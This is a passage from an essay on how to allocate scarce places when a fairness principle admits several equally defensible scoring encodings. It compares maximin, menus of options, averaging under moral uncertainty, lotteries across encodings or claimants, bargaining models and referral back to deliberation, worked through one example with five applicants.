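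### From unanimity to caution

A well-known argument in decision theory for judging options by their worst case starts from something like the agreement rule. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) consider a person who has a set of probability estimates for the states of the world instead of a single one. They call a preference *objectively rational* if she can convince others that it is right, and *subjectively rational* if others can't convince her that it is wrong.

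They then state conditions under which these two kinds of preference take a simple form. If *C* is her set of probability estimates and *u* measures how good each outcome is, then:

- *f* is objectively at least as good as *g* if the expected value of *u* is at least as high for *f* as for *g* on every estimate in *C*.
- *f* is subjectively at least as good as *g* if the lowest expected value of *u* across *C* is at least as high for *f* as for *g*.

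The objective ranking requires unanimity, so it leaves many pairs of options unranked. The subjective ranking is maximin, and it ranks every pair.

Two axioms connect them. *Consistency* requires her to keep every preference that is objectively rational. *Caution* requires her to regard an option whose result is the same in every state as at least as good as an uncertain one, unless the uncertain one is at least as good on every estimate.

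A bet shows why these axioms lead to maximin. Suppose it pays £100 if it rains, a decision-maker's estimates of the chance of rain run from 30% to 60%, and each extra pound is worth the same to her. The bet beats a sure £20 on every estimate, so Consistency requires her to prefer the bet. Against a sure £40, the bet is better on some estimates and worse on others, so Caution requires her to regard the £40 as at least as good. The same holds for any sure amount above £30, while Consistency favours the bet over any amount below it. The bet must therefore be worth £30 to her, which is its expected value on the most pessimistic estimate.

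Consistency is easy to accept, but Gilboa and colleagues concede that Caution is much more demanding and that critics often call maximin unreasonable. They also consider replacing Caution with *independence*, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option never changes their order in the subjective ranking. The decision maker must then maximize ordinary expected value using a single estimate from the set.

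To use this argument, an allocator has to replace the probability estimates with encodings. The estimates differ only in how likely they make each outcome. The same *u* measures how good an outcome is under all of them, so the expected values are in one unit and can be compared to find the lowest. Encodings differ in how good they rate the outcomes, so their scores have no common unit unless somebody supplies one.

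The allocator also has no option like a sure £40. Everyone knows what will happen if B, C, D or E gets the place, but the encodings disagree about how good each outcome is. Leaving the place empty is the only option with the same score under every encoding, and that score is 0. No encoding ranks any applicant below that, so Caution never applies and the argument can't establish maximin.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, offer a closer parallel. In their model, a person knows the probabilities but is unsure which utility function to use to evaluate a gamble. For each function, she works out the sure amount of money as good as the gamble, and she values the gamble at the lowest of these amounts. If she thinks an even chance of $0 or $10,000 could be worth anything from $3,500 to $4,500 to her, she will pay at most $3,500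 for it.

Converting everything into money gives the utility functions a common unit. A programme could similarly use an applicant as the unit. If the unit is a place for A, D is worth 0.89, 0.82 and 0.89 under the three encodings, and C is worth 0.67, 0.88 and 0.67, so D has the better worst case. If the unit is a place for E, D is worth 2.67, 1.75 and 2.67, and C is worth 2, 1.88 and 2, so C has the better worst case. A common unit makes the scores comparable, but someone has to choose it, and in this case that choice determines who gets the place.

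Caution can also favour whoever already has something. *Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2022) traces the *endowment effect*, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it, to caution combined with uncertainty about which utility function to use. A cautious allocator might similarly leave a place with its present holder. An agreement rule with the wrong default would do the same.

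So caution isn't a very compelling reason for choosing D, because giving D the place isn't safe from B's point of view. A better argument is that the allocator can answer objections from supporters of any encoding. If B appeals to Low bar, the allocator can reply that even Low bar gives D 80% of B's score. If C appeals to Average, the allocator can reply that Average gives D 93% of C's score. This argument doesn't need a sure option, though it does assume that such percentages mean something.

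### Offering a short menu

If no single allocation does well enough under every encoding, a small set of them might. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, study this idea for policies that affect several groups. They judge a policy by a *p-mean* of the benefits *x₁*, …, *x_N* that it brings to *N* groups:

M_p = ((x₁^p + … + x_N^p) / N)^(1/p)

The power mean of the groups' benefits is the ordinary average when *p* is 1. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the worst-off group's benefit as *p* approaches minus infinity. If two groups receive 2 and 8, these three values are 5, 4 and 2. Each value of *p* is in effect a different encoding of "make the groups well off, but don't neglect the ones that do badly", and a small change in *p* can greatly change which policy is best.

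A portfolio is *α-approximate* if, for every *p* up to 1, it contains a policy that achieves at least a share *α* of the highest possible p-mean. Kim and colleagues build one by starting with the best policy for a very low *p*. They then search for a higher *p* up to which that policy still achieves at least the share *α*, add the best policy for that new *p*, and repeat until *p* reaches 1.

This takes at most on the order of ln κ / ln(1/α) policies, where κ is the ratio between the largest and smallest rewards that a policy can bring a group at any step. Squaring κ only doubles this bound. Raising α from 0.6 to 0.9 makes it nearly five times as large.

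One test used data from ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends health information to mothers by automated voice message. Health workers can also telephone a limited number of the women each week, and a policy decides whom they call. With α set at 0.60, the method produced three policies that favoured different age groups and education levels.

But a single policy was already nearly good enough. When the method returned only one policy, it achieved 92% of the best possible result at every *p* that the researchers checked. The corresponding figures were 71% in a simulation of aid after a natural disaster and 66% in a simulation of a taxi driver choosing which routes to serve. A portfolio with one member is an allocation with a good worst ratio, so these figures show how much the loss from compromising can vary.

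In our example, the best menu of one is D, with a worst ratio of 0.8. The best menu of two is B and D. It contains the first choice under Low bar and the first choice under High bar, and D achieves 93% of C's score under Average. The programme has only one place left, so somebody has to choose between B and D. Kim and colleagues likewise leave the final decision to the people in charge.

A menu also leaves out C, who might resent it. C has the highest score under Average, 7.5, but is omitted because D's score of 7 is almost as good. Despite the similar scores, C gets a place under one allocation and nothing under the other. Standards such as "within 10% of the best" make sense when allocations with similar scores treat people similarly, which they often don't when places are scarce.

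The same thing happens when choosing where to open pharmacies. In *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location*, Gupta, Moondra and Singh (2025) considered adding ten pharmacies in Mississippi to the 206 that belonged to three large chains. They divided residents into 16 groups by poverty, congressional district and whether they lived in a town. Their menu contained several layouts, all of which reduced the number of poor areas far from a pharmacy from 348 to around 300. But the layouts differed in which groups they helped most. The one that minimised the groups' total travel distance cut the average journey for poor rural residents by 14% in the fourth district and 12% in the second. The one that minimised the longest group distance cut it by less than 1% in the fourth district and 19% in the second.

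Gupta and colleagues also prove that, in some cases of this problem, a menu must grow with the number of groups to stay within a fixed factor of the best result for every objective. In those cases, when there are enough groups, no single layout is even roughly good for every objective. If the encodings are weighted sums of many considerations, the menu may have to grow exponentially with the number of considerations.

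A practical advantage of menus is that people can argue about actual pharmacies, or about B and D, without agreeing on a value of *p* or the height of a bar.

### Averaging the scores

Instead of looking for the worst score, an allocator could average them. MacAskill and his co-authors defend a rule of this kind for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. They call the strength of the reasons for choosing an option its *choiceworthiness*, and recommend the option with the highest *expected choiceworthiness*. If encoding *i* has weight *wᵢ* and the weights add up to 1, the equivalent for an applicant is

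w₁s₁(x) + w₂s₂(x) + … + w_n s_n(x).

With equal weights, B gets 5.5, C gets 6.5, D gets 7.67 and E gets 3.33, so D wins again. The weights have to be quite lopsided to change this. C wins only if Average has more than 80% of the weight. If Average and High bar have equal weights, B wins only if Low bar has more than 68%.

The main argument for averaging is that it takes account of both how likely a theory is to be right and how much is at stake if it is. Suppose someone thinks one theory is slightly more likely than another. An act is slightly better than doing nothing according to the more likely theory, but gravely wrong according to the other. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be reckless to go ahead. They also argue that we already handle uncertainty about facts by taking expected values, and that it would be arbitrary to treat moral uncertainty differently.

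When we average the scores, High bar's score of 0 lowers B's average but doesn't by itself rule her out, and the same holds for any other single encoding. If we add the encoding that counts only points of benefit above 5, D still wins narrowly, with 6 to C's 5.88.

On the other hand, an average score, unlike a worst score, depends on how we count encodings. If the admissible set contained five low bars, at 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, and we gave each the same weight as Average and High bar, B would beat D. B's worst score would still be 0, because adding rules that score people exactly as an existing rule does can't change anyone's worst score.

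It is also unclear what the weights mean. In MacAskill's theory, they are *credences*, a person's degrees of confidence in each theory. If the principle has a single correct encoding that nobody has identified, an allocator could have credences about which one it is, and the fact that the encodings are equally defensible might justify making those credences equal. But someone with no reason to favour any encoding may have no definite credences at all. MacAskill and his co-authors mention the view that maximin is the right rule for people who have no idea how likely the outcomes are. And if the principle is underdetermined, no encoding is uniquely correct, so the weights can't be probabilities of being correct. They would have to be shares of influence over the decision, which need a different justification.

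The problem of scale affects averages too. With Average out of 100 and equal weights, C gets 29 and D gets 28.67, so C wins.

*Moral Uncertainty* discusses this problem at length. Utilitarians value every gain in wellbeing equally, while prioritarians give more weight to gains for people who are worse off. One might try to put the two theories on a common scale by assuming that saving a life is worth the same on both. Suppose the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length in years, and a drug would give someone nine more years. If the patient is 16, the gain is 9 for the utilitarian and 1 for the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit is worth nine utilitarian ones. If the patient is 64, one prioritarian unit is worth about 17 utilitarian ones, so the exchange rate depends on whose life we use to set it.

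When theories aren't comparable, we can rescale them so that each has the same influence. Ted Lockhart proposed giving the best option the same value under every theory, and likewise the worst. MacAskill and his co-authors object that this gives too much influence to theories that put nearly every option at one extreme or the other. Suppose someone has 1% confidence in a theory that forbids all lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. If the two theories' extremes count equally, a lie is as bad under the first theory as those ten billion lives are under the second, so she shouldn't lie even to save her family from a murderer. MacAskill and his co-authors prefer to give every theory's scores the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are.

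Both methods can be applied to the four remaining applicants:

| Equal-weight average | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as written | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.67 | 3.33 |
| Average out of 100 | 25 | 29 | 28.67 | 15.33 |
| Same best and worst (0 to 1) | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| Same variance (mean 0, variance 1) | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.76 | −1.18 |

D wins under either method, whatever scale Average originally used, so C won in the second row only because of the units. But rescaling makes sense only if the encodings should have equal influence, and the results depend on which applicants we include.

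An average of encodings can look like another encoding. With equal weights, the average of Low bar, Average and High bar gives anyone with a benefit of at least 5 a score of 5/6 × need + 1/6 × benefit. For someone like B, with a benefit of at least 3 but less than 5, the score is 1/2 × need + 1/6 × benefit. This rule is exact enough for a program to run, and it fits the principle's wording because both need and benefit affect its decisions. It also keeps any ranking that all three encodings agree on.

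The rule would probably fail the test that requires a reason for each parameter. Nobody has suggested that need matters five times as much as benefit. The 5/6 weight on need comes from averaging two rules that rank people by need alone with one that counts need and benefit equally, and it would change if another specifier joined in. The people who hold the principle could still decide that the rule expresses what they meant. If they added it as a fourth encoding and averaged again with equal weights, they would get the same rule back, so averaging doesn't keep producing new rules.

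If they don't accept the average as a rendering of their principle, it can still guide a decision while the question is open. That is how MacAskill and his co-authors treat expected choiceworthiness. Susan should choose the option that is slightly wrong under either theory, but she has no reason to believe a theory on which it would be right. The allocator could likewise give D the place without claiming that the principle requires it, and would then owe B and C an explanation of why the programme averages scores at all.

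## Drawing lots between encodings

B and C can object to any rule that is certain to give D the second place, because it leaves them no chance of a place that each would get under an equally defensible encoding. In a lottery across encodings, the allocator draws one encoding at random, with stated weights, and follows it, so B and C each have a chance.

A person's chance of a place is then the total weight of the encodings that select them. If Low bar, Average and High bar each have a weight of one third, A is certain to get a place, B, C and D each have a chance of one third, and E has none.

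In a lottery among claimants, the allocator draws names instead of encodings. If the allocator drew two of the five names at random, everyone would have a two-fifths chance, so A would miss out more often than not and E would do as well as B. The allocator could instead give A a place and draw one name from B, C and D. Each of them would then have a one-third chance, as in the equal lottery across encodings, but the chances match only because exactly one encoding selects each of them. If a specifier replaced Average with another rule that selected A and D, drawing an encoding would give D a two-thirds chance and B one third, while drawing between their names would give each of them one half.

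The two methods can also differ when encodings disagree about several places. Suppose one encoding selects P and Q and another selects R and S. Drawing an encoding yields one of those pairs, but drawing two names could yield P and R, a combination that neither encoding selects.

Drawing an encoding by lot avoids some of the problems with robust criteria, because the draw uses only the list of people each encoding selects. Reporting Average's scores out of 100 makes no difference, and a score of 0 under High bar can't rule B out. Under the worst-ratio rule, D lost the place when we added the encoding that multiplies need by points of benefit above 5. In a draw, adding it only raises C's chance from one third to one half.

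### Broome's argument from claims

The best-known argument for giving people chances comes from John Broome's 1990 paper "Fairness". Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply it to software that allocates scarce goods. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some reasons for giving a person a good are claims, meaning that others owe it to her as a matter of fairness. Need, merit and desert can all ground claims.
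2. Fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength.
3. When a good can't be divided, giving it to the person with the strongest claim simply overrides everyone else's.
4. A chance of getting the good partly satisfies a claim that the allocator can't satisfy outright. Broome calls this "surrogate satisfaction".
5. So the allocator should hold a lottery in which stronger claims bring larger chances and weaker claims still bring some.

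*Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (Sharadin 2016) presents the demand for proportion as the core of Broome's theory. Broome's argument starts from equal claims. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, most people agree that they should have equal chances. It would then be odd if a patient with a very slightly weaker claim had no chance.

The fourth premise is easier to doubt. If B loses the draw, she has no place, just as if the allocator had turned her away without a draw. Broome can reply that the allocator at least took her claim into account, but it is debatable how much that is worth to her.

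Broome also thinks that other things matter besides fairness. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as saying that fairness is perfectly achieved if all the candidates get the same amount, even if they get nothing. When people have equal claims, leaving the second place empty would therefore be fairer than holding a lottery for it, and the reason to fill it is the good this does. The good at stake can also outweigh the fairness of a lottery. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), Broome argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that you should save the five anyway.

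The argument for a lottery across encodings also needs a link between the encodings and people's claims. If need grounds claims, B has a claim, since nobody needs a place more than she does. But she would have it even if nobody had written the Low bar encoding. E also needs a place, so E has a claim, though a weaker one, and no encoding selects E.

Broome's theory therefore seems to recommend a lottery among claimants. Jain and colleagues describe one that fills the places one at a time and gives each remaining person a chance proportional to the strength of their claim. If we measure strength by Low bar's scores, A gets one of the two places only 49% of the time, compared with 53% for B and 18% for E, even though A is the one applicant whom every encoding selects.

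That lottery also needs a measure of how strong each claim is, which the encodings disagree about. If the allocator used High bar's scores, B would have no claim and therefore no chance of winning. So the allocator would have to choose an encoding before drawing any names.

An encoding's support for B could instead be evidence about her claim. If the principle has a correct encoding that nobody can identify, B, C or D might have the strongest claim to the second place. But a chance of having the strongest claim doesn't itself give B a claim. Similarly, if there is a one-in-three chance that Ann lent Bob some money, Bob doesn't owe her a third of it. The uncertainty is still a reason not to treat B as though she certainly had the weaker claim.

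If the principle is underdetermined, it doesn't make the claim of B, C or D stronger than the other two. It would then be natural to treat them as equals, which justifies giving each person an equal chance, however many encodings select them. Broome's argument supports drawing lots between the contested recipients more directly than between encodings.

### Lotteries in machine learning

Jain and colleagues face a similar problem, model multiplicity, in which equally accurate models disagree about whose claim is strongest. They turn Broome's theory into two conditions: people with stronger claims must have a greater chance, and stronger claims must not completely override weaker ones. Giving every place to the top scorers breaks both conditions, since everyone below the cut-off has no chance, however much their claims differ. A lottery with equal chances breaks the first.

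Jain and colleagues accept an objection to weighted lotteries from the philosopher Brad Hooker, and illustrate it with two patients who need the same kidney. One has a 99% chance of surviving with it and the other has a 1% chance. A weighted lottery would occasionally give the kidney to the second patient, which seems very unfair to the first. Jain and colleagues therefore also allow a partial lottery, in which the people with the strongest claims get places outright, those with the weakest get nothing, and the rest enter a draw.

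One version closely resembles a lottery across encodings. The allocator trains several models, gives a place to everyone selected by all of them, and draws lots for the remaining places. Each person's weight in the draw is the share of models that select them. If we use our three encodings instead of the models, A gets a place and B, C and D each enter the draw with a weight of one third.

The researchers tested this on Swiss unemployment data from 2003, assuming that a quarter of the people could receive assistance. They counted a place as well used if it went to someone who stayed unemployed for at least a year. For each type of model, they trained 11 versions on different halves of the training data and based the draw on the disagreement between them. They also tried an equally large draw among people near the cut-off.

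| Type of model | Places filled by draw | Well used, no draw | Well used, draw based on disagreement | Well used, draw near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14.0% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest | 32.2% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Decision tree | 73.7% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

The draws based on disagreement made the allocation only slightly less effective. With random forests, the allocator could fill almost a third of the places by lot and use them nearly as well as before.

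Lotteries can also stop the same people from losing everywhere. Jain and colleagues simulated several organisations that each had places for a quarter of the applicants and held a partial lottery for half of those places. When most applicants had claims of middling strength, the lottery reduced the expected value of the allocations by about 2%. With three or more organisations, the share of people rejected by every organisation fell by more than 20%. If B applied to five programmes with the same four rivals, and all five followed a rule that selects D, she would lose every time. If each programme instead independently drew one of the three encodings at random, with equal chances, her chance of losing every time would be about 13%.

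The Swiss models all predict whether someone will stay unemployed, so the researchers could check who did and measure how much a lottery between the models worsened the allocation. How much a lottery between encodings would worsen it depends on which encoding we use to measure it, so the Swiss figures don't show that the loss would be small.

### Comparing the lottery with choosing D

We can compare the equal lottery with guaranteeing D a place by calculating the expected score of the person who gets the second place.

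| Second place | Low bar | Average | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lottery between B, C and D | 8 | 7 | 4.67 |
| D for certain | 8 | 7 | 8 |

The lottery scores no better than D under any encoding, and much worse under High bar. B's and C's scores average 8 under Low bar and 7 under Average, the same as D's. Moving equal chances from B and C to D therefore leaves the lottery's score unchanged under those two encodings and clearly improves it under High bar.

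The ties are exact only because of the particular numbers chosen. If C's benefit were 9.5 instead of 9, the lottery would be slightly better than D under Average. But the example shows that a lottery is sometimes no better than a compromise under any of the encodings. The case for the lottery then has to rest on something the scores leave out, such as fairness to B and C.

An allocator could also improve the worst case by drawing lots. Suppose D gets the place with probability 5/6 and B with probability 1/6. The expected score is then 83% of the best available under Low bar and High bar, and 92% under Average. The lowest of these is 83%, compared with 80% for D alone.

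This is a robust allocation that uses a random device. It gives B just enough of a chance to raise the result under Low bar without lowering it too far under High bar, rather than a chance based on the one encoding in three that selects her. C has no chance, although Average selects C.

The mix also depends on which robust criterion the allocator uses. Without a lottery, D won on all three criteria. With one, giving D a probability of 4/5 and B 1/5 minimizes the worst expected regret, while giving D 3/5 and C 2/5 maximizes the worst expected score. These improvements exist only before the draw. If B is drawn, her score under High bar is still 0.

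### Where the weights come from

Equal weights give duplicated encodings more influence, though equal weighting seems natural when there is no reason to favour any encoding. If someone adds a version of Low bar with the bar at 2, B's chance rises from one third to one half, and C's and D's fall to one quarter each. A specifier who wanted B to win could keep raising B's chance by submitting more versions of Low bar.

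The allocator could count encodings as one if they select the same people from the actual applicants, which would restore the equal thirds. It could instead first divide the weight equally between the rules with a bar and those without one. With the original three encodings, C would then have a chance of one half, and B and D one quarter each. We can have no reason to favour an encoding and still not know which of these divisions to make equal.

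Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, avoid this problem by using credences. They imagine a parliament inside the head of someone unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. If she has 90% credence in utilitarianism, it has 90 delegates out of 100, and dividing it into ten equally likely variants gives each variant nine, so the total stays at 90. In the same way, if an allocator had a credence of one third that some low bar is right, the allocator would have to divide that third between the bars at 2 and 3, and B's chance would stay at one third.

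If the principle is underdetermined, the weights can't come from credences, but they could come from public support. *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule* (Saunders 2010) describes *lottery voting*, in which everyone votes for an option and one randomly chosen vote decides the outcome. Every voter has the same chance of being decisive, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. If 60% of the people who hold the principle voted for Low bar, B would have a 60% chance. Adding near-duplicate encodings would not raise their combined chance, because a bar at 2 would take votes from the bar at 3.

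Saunders thinks lottery voting may be preferable to majority rule when the same minority would otherwise lose every time. If 60% always vote for Low bar, majority rule gives the other 40% no influence over who gets the second place in any round. But an encoding's popularity is evidence that it is faithful to the principle only if people vote on what they meant by the principle rather than on which applicant they like.

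Another way to deal with duplicates is to draw lots between the groups of people the encodings select. Vong (2020), in *Weighing Up Weighted Lotteries*, designed a weighted lottery for cases where such groups overlap, as ours do because A belongs to all of them. As Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024) explain in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, every claimant starts with the same weight and distributes it among the groups they belong to, according to how many of the other members could also be saved without them. In our example, the groups A with B, A with C and A with D are in symmetrical positions, so each has a one-third chance. A bar at 2 adds no new group, so these chances stay the same.

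The main dispute about Vong's lottery concerns groups of different sizes. Suppose 1,000 people are in danger, and a rescuer can save either of two groups of 500 or any two people. Jens Timmermann's rival lottery gives just under a 50% chance of saving 500 people, which Vong considers deeply implausible. Vong's own gives about 67%. But Tank and colleagues calculate that if the rescuer could save any three people instead of any two, Vong's figure would fall to about 25%. They suggest comparing lotteries by the expected number of people saved, without setting a minimum standard. The dispute doesn't affect our example, because every group has two people. It could matter to a programme with a fixed budget if one encoding selected a few large households and another selected many small ones.

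### Bargains, shares and reserved places

In Newberry and Ord's proposal, delegates negotiate and then vote, instead of going straight from weights to a draw. The delegates expect each option to win with a chance equal to its share of the votes, which Newberry and Ord call *proportional chances voting*. Even a small party might get its way, so larger parties have a reason to offer it a compromise.

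With equal numbers of delegates for our three encodings, D is the obvious compromise. The delegates for Low bar and Average would lose nothing by agreeing to it, and those for High bar would gain. If the bar at 2 had its own delegates, both groups of low-bar delegates would refuse, because the lottery would then give them an expected score of 8.5 instead of 8. All the delegates could still agree to a three-quarters chance of D and a one-quarter chance of B. This gives the same expected scores as the lottery under Low bar and Average, and raises the expected score under High bar from 3.5 to 6.

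After the vote, Newberry and Ord choose the option with the most votes, so that an option with hardly any support can't win by luck. The delegates still bargain as though a draw will follow, which works because they are imaginary. Real representatives of the encodings would soon notice that the draw never happens, and a majority would stop making concessions.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, imagine Jane, who is torn between a moral theory that recommends giving her fortune to a deworming charity and one that recommends soup kitchens. They think she should split the money in proportion to her credence in each theory. For choices that can't be divided, one version of their proposal gives each theory a lottery ticket and lets the theories' representatives make deals before the draw.

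In one of their cases, ten giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, and both shafts are about to flood. One theory values all the animals equally, while the other values a canary at a quarter of a giraffe. Fully protecting either shaft kills every animal in the other. Tossing a coin to decide which shaft to protect has an expected value of 15 under the first theory and 7.5 under the second. Protecting neither shaft lets some of both kinds survive, which is better than the coin toss under both theories, so the representatives agree to protect neither.

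Sometimes no deal is possible. Suppose someone has 10% credence in a theory that requires her to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, and 90% in one that forbids it. If she drew lots weighted by her credences, she would push him one time in ten. One of the paper's three authors finds randomising here plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive. They therefore offer a second version, in which she takes the option with the greatest chance of winning the draw, so she doesn't push him.

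If our programme gave out money, it could avoid a draw. Suppose the second place were a grant of $3,000. With equal weights, B, C and D could have $1,000 each. Each would get part of what they had asked for, which should be better, on Broome's theory, than a chance of getting all of it. But a third of a grant may be much less than a third as useful. If $1,000 doesn't cover the cost of a course, B gains nothing from it, and under the principle we shouldn't help where help does little good.

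A programme with many places could reserve some for each encoding, but this can exclude someone whom every encoding would select. Suppose the programme has three places and each encoding fills one in turn. If High bar goes first, it selects A. Average then selects C, and Low bar selects B. D gets no place, although each encoding would select D if it filled all three places alone. To avoid this, the programme should first give places to everyone whom all the encodings select, and divide only the remaining places between the encodings.

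It can also help to consider several rounds together. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a case with two decisions and two theories, where each theory gives much more weight to a different decision. If the decisions are made separately, each ends in a draw. If they are made together, each decision can follow the theory that gives it more weight. A programme could do the same with a year's places if it knew enough about future applicants to make the trade.

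### One draw or a draw each time

If the programme runs every month, it can draw an encoding once and keep it, or draw again each month. Suppose the same five kinds of people apply each month for 30 months. A single draw would give all 30 contested places to people like B, to people like C, or to people like D. Monthly draws would give each of these three kinds about ten places, usually between five and 15. Each of these applicants has a one-third chance either way, but the programme's overall results depend much more on chance with a single draw.

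Monthly draws, however, can treat similar people differently in ways that no encoding supports. Suppose in January the applicant in B's position has a need of 10 and a benefit of 4. The programme draws High bar and turns her away. In February B applies, with the same need and a benefit of 3, and the programme draws Low bar and accepts her. Low bar would have accepted both, and Average and High bar would have rejected both, so no encoding would accept B while rejecting someone who needed a place just as much and would have gained more from it.

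*Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) discusses a similar problem. In one version of the Alpha and Omega case, Alpha can pay $100 now so that Omega receives thousands later, but it is indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega. Paying is best if they are the same person, and refusing is best if they are not. Williams develops a view on which Alpha should choose at random, giving each option a probability equal to the share of admissible precise readings of "Alpha is Omega" that favour it.

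Suppose Alpha pays, and someone then offers to return half the money if he cancels Omega's reward. If he chose at random again, he might accept, and he would then have lost $50 for nothing, whoever Omega is. If each choice were an independent coin flip, this would happen a quarter of the time. Williams's solution is that Alpha's first choice should bind him, so once he has paid, he should ignore every way of making the sentence precise under which he shouldn't have paid.

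This means that after the programme rejects the January applicant under High bar, it should stop using Low bar and therefore reject B in February. It could still switch to Average if both High bar and Average supported all its decisions so far. A single draw is simpler and prevents such conflicts from the start. The programme could keep the result until the people who hold the principle gave their own answer.

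Williams wouldn't recommend a public lottery. He distinguishes choosing at random from choosing to toss a coin. Even with a small payment for using the coin, tossing it has a value of 56 if Alpha is Omega, compared with 100 for paying. If Alpha isn't Omega, tossing it has a value of −94, compared with −90 for refusing. Tossing the coin is not the best option under any way of making the sentence precise, so Williams's rule forbids it. Likewise, under each of our encodings, the equal lottery across them scores below that encoding's first choice.

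This objection seems weaker for an institution than for Alpha. An official who simply chooses between B and C may favour one without realising it, and the applicants can't check whether that happened. A public coin toss avoids both problems, which the encodings' scores don't measure.

Williams's rule forbids compromises for the same reason. If it is indeterminate whether a patient is alive, the rule allows expensive treatment or none, but not a cheap, mediocre treatment that isn't best in either case. The rule allows D in our original example because High bar selects D. But if the admissible encodings were weighted averages with a weight on need between 0.5 and 0.7, D would have almost no chance of being chosen, despite being the safest choice.

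The law professor Samaha notes in *Randomization in Adjudication* that American courts assign hundreds of thousands of cases a year to judges by lot, but are unwilling to decide a case's merits that way. Because judges differ, the assignment still affects many outcomes. Drawing an encoding by lot is similar to drawing a judge, because the case is then decided on a definite set of reasons.

The comparison has limits. Jain and colleagues reject lotteries over criminal verdicts because a defendant's guilt doesn't depend on how she compares with other defendants, but our applicants are competing for one place, and two of them must be rejected. When similar applicants can't all have the same result, giving them similar chances is a reasonable way to treat them alike, though it is less reassuring to the January applicant than a rule that would also have rejected B.

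### Whether a lottery abandons reasons

The draw settles only what is still open after reasons are used to exclude the mistaken encodings, give A a place and turn E away. This answers a possible objection that a lottery gives up on reasons, when people who state a fairness principle want reasons to decide who gets help.

Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, argues that people often have to choose when their reasons don't single out an option. He distinguishes four ways of doing so: picking, randomising, deferring and judging. If we apply these terms loosely to our example, an official picks when she takes one of the three names for no particular reason, and randomises when she uses a device such as a die. She defers when she lets someone else's choice settle it, and judges when she makes a judgement call that goes beyond what her reasons establish. Refusing to draw lots therefore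 doesn't guarantee a reasoned decision, because the official may just pick instead.

Randomising adds protection against bad reasons. Stone calls this the sanitising effect of lotteries in *The Luck of the Draw*, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. If a die decides, C gains no advantage from having a brother who works for the programme. But a lottery also excludes good reasons, so Stone recommends one when the bad reasons it keeps out outweigh the good ones.

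By that test, the choice between the lottery and D depends on whether D's scores are a good reason to choose D. If a score of 8 under High bar really means much more than B's 0, and D's other scores are nearly as good as the best, drawing lots discards useful information. If the scores only rank people, it discards less. D's consistently high rank is still some reason to choose D, but an allocator might reasonably set that reason aside to keep officials' preferences out of the decision.

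The lottery keeps them out only if officials can't influence it in other ways. They should fix the weights before they know who has applied, and they shouldn't be able to repeat a draw whose result they dislike. They also have to decide which results of the die stand for which encoding. A discussion in the Tanner Lectures (2024) points out that another lottery can't always make this decision, so at some stage somebody has to pick. With a fair die, the choice is harmless, because B's chance is one third whether 1 and 2 stand for Low bar or High bar.

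## Returning the question to deliberation

A draw can fill the second place, but the programme learns nothing from it about what the people who accepted the principle would want for someone like B. In a referral, the allocator asks those people, or their representatives, and follows their answer.

The allocator should return to deliberation only the questions the encodings leave open. Everyone involved already accepts the principle, and under all three encodings A gets a place and E does not. People still need to settle who gets the second place and the choice that divides the encodings, such as how small a benefit counts as little. Starting again from "whom should we help?" would take longer and might produce a different principle, which would also need encoding. People are entitled to change the principle, but the allocator should record whether they amended it or explained it.

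The question also has to make sense to someone who has never seen the scoring system. Few people have a view on whether a threshold should be 3 or 5, but more could say whether help is worth giving if they knew what a benefit of 3 meant in a person's life.

### One question about B

Suppose the programme describes what a place does for someone with a benefit of 3 and asks people whether that is "little good". If they say yes, Low bar is mistaken, because it treats 3 as enough. If they say no, High bar is mistaken, because it treats 3 as too little. Average has no bar at that level, so neither answer rules it out. The worst ratios, again calculated from each encoding's best score for the second place, then change as follows.

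| Answer | Encodings left | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | All three | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Yes, 3 is little good | Average, High bar | 0 | 0.75 | 0.933 |
| No, 3 is enough | Low bar, Average | 0.867 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

After a "yes", D is still the robust choice. After a "no", B has the best worst-case ratio and the smallest worst-case regret (1 point, against 2 for D), though D still has the best worst-case score, by 7 to 6.5. High bar was the only encoding that had counted heavily against B, and the only one that had selected D. The answer from the people who hold the principle can therefore move the place from D to B.

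Neither answer ends the disagreement. If the answer is "yes", Average selects C and High bar selects D. If it is "no", Low bar selects B and Average selects C. The programme would then have to ask a second question, about how much weight to give need relative to benefit, or apply one of the other responses to the two remaining encodings.

The programme could instead start by asking whether someone like C should come before someone like D, which might settle the matter at once. Low bar and High bar both rank D above C, so an answer of "C" rules out both, and Average gives C the place. An answer of "D" rules out only Average, so either B or D could still get the place. The drawback is that people would be choosing between two applicants, whereas with the question about "little good" they would be explaining what their own words meant.

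### Fair process in health care

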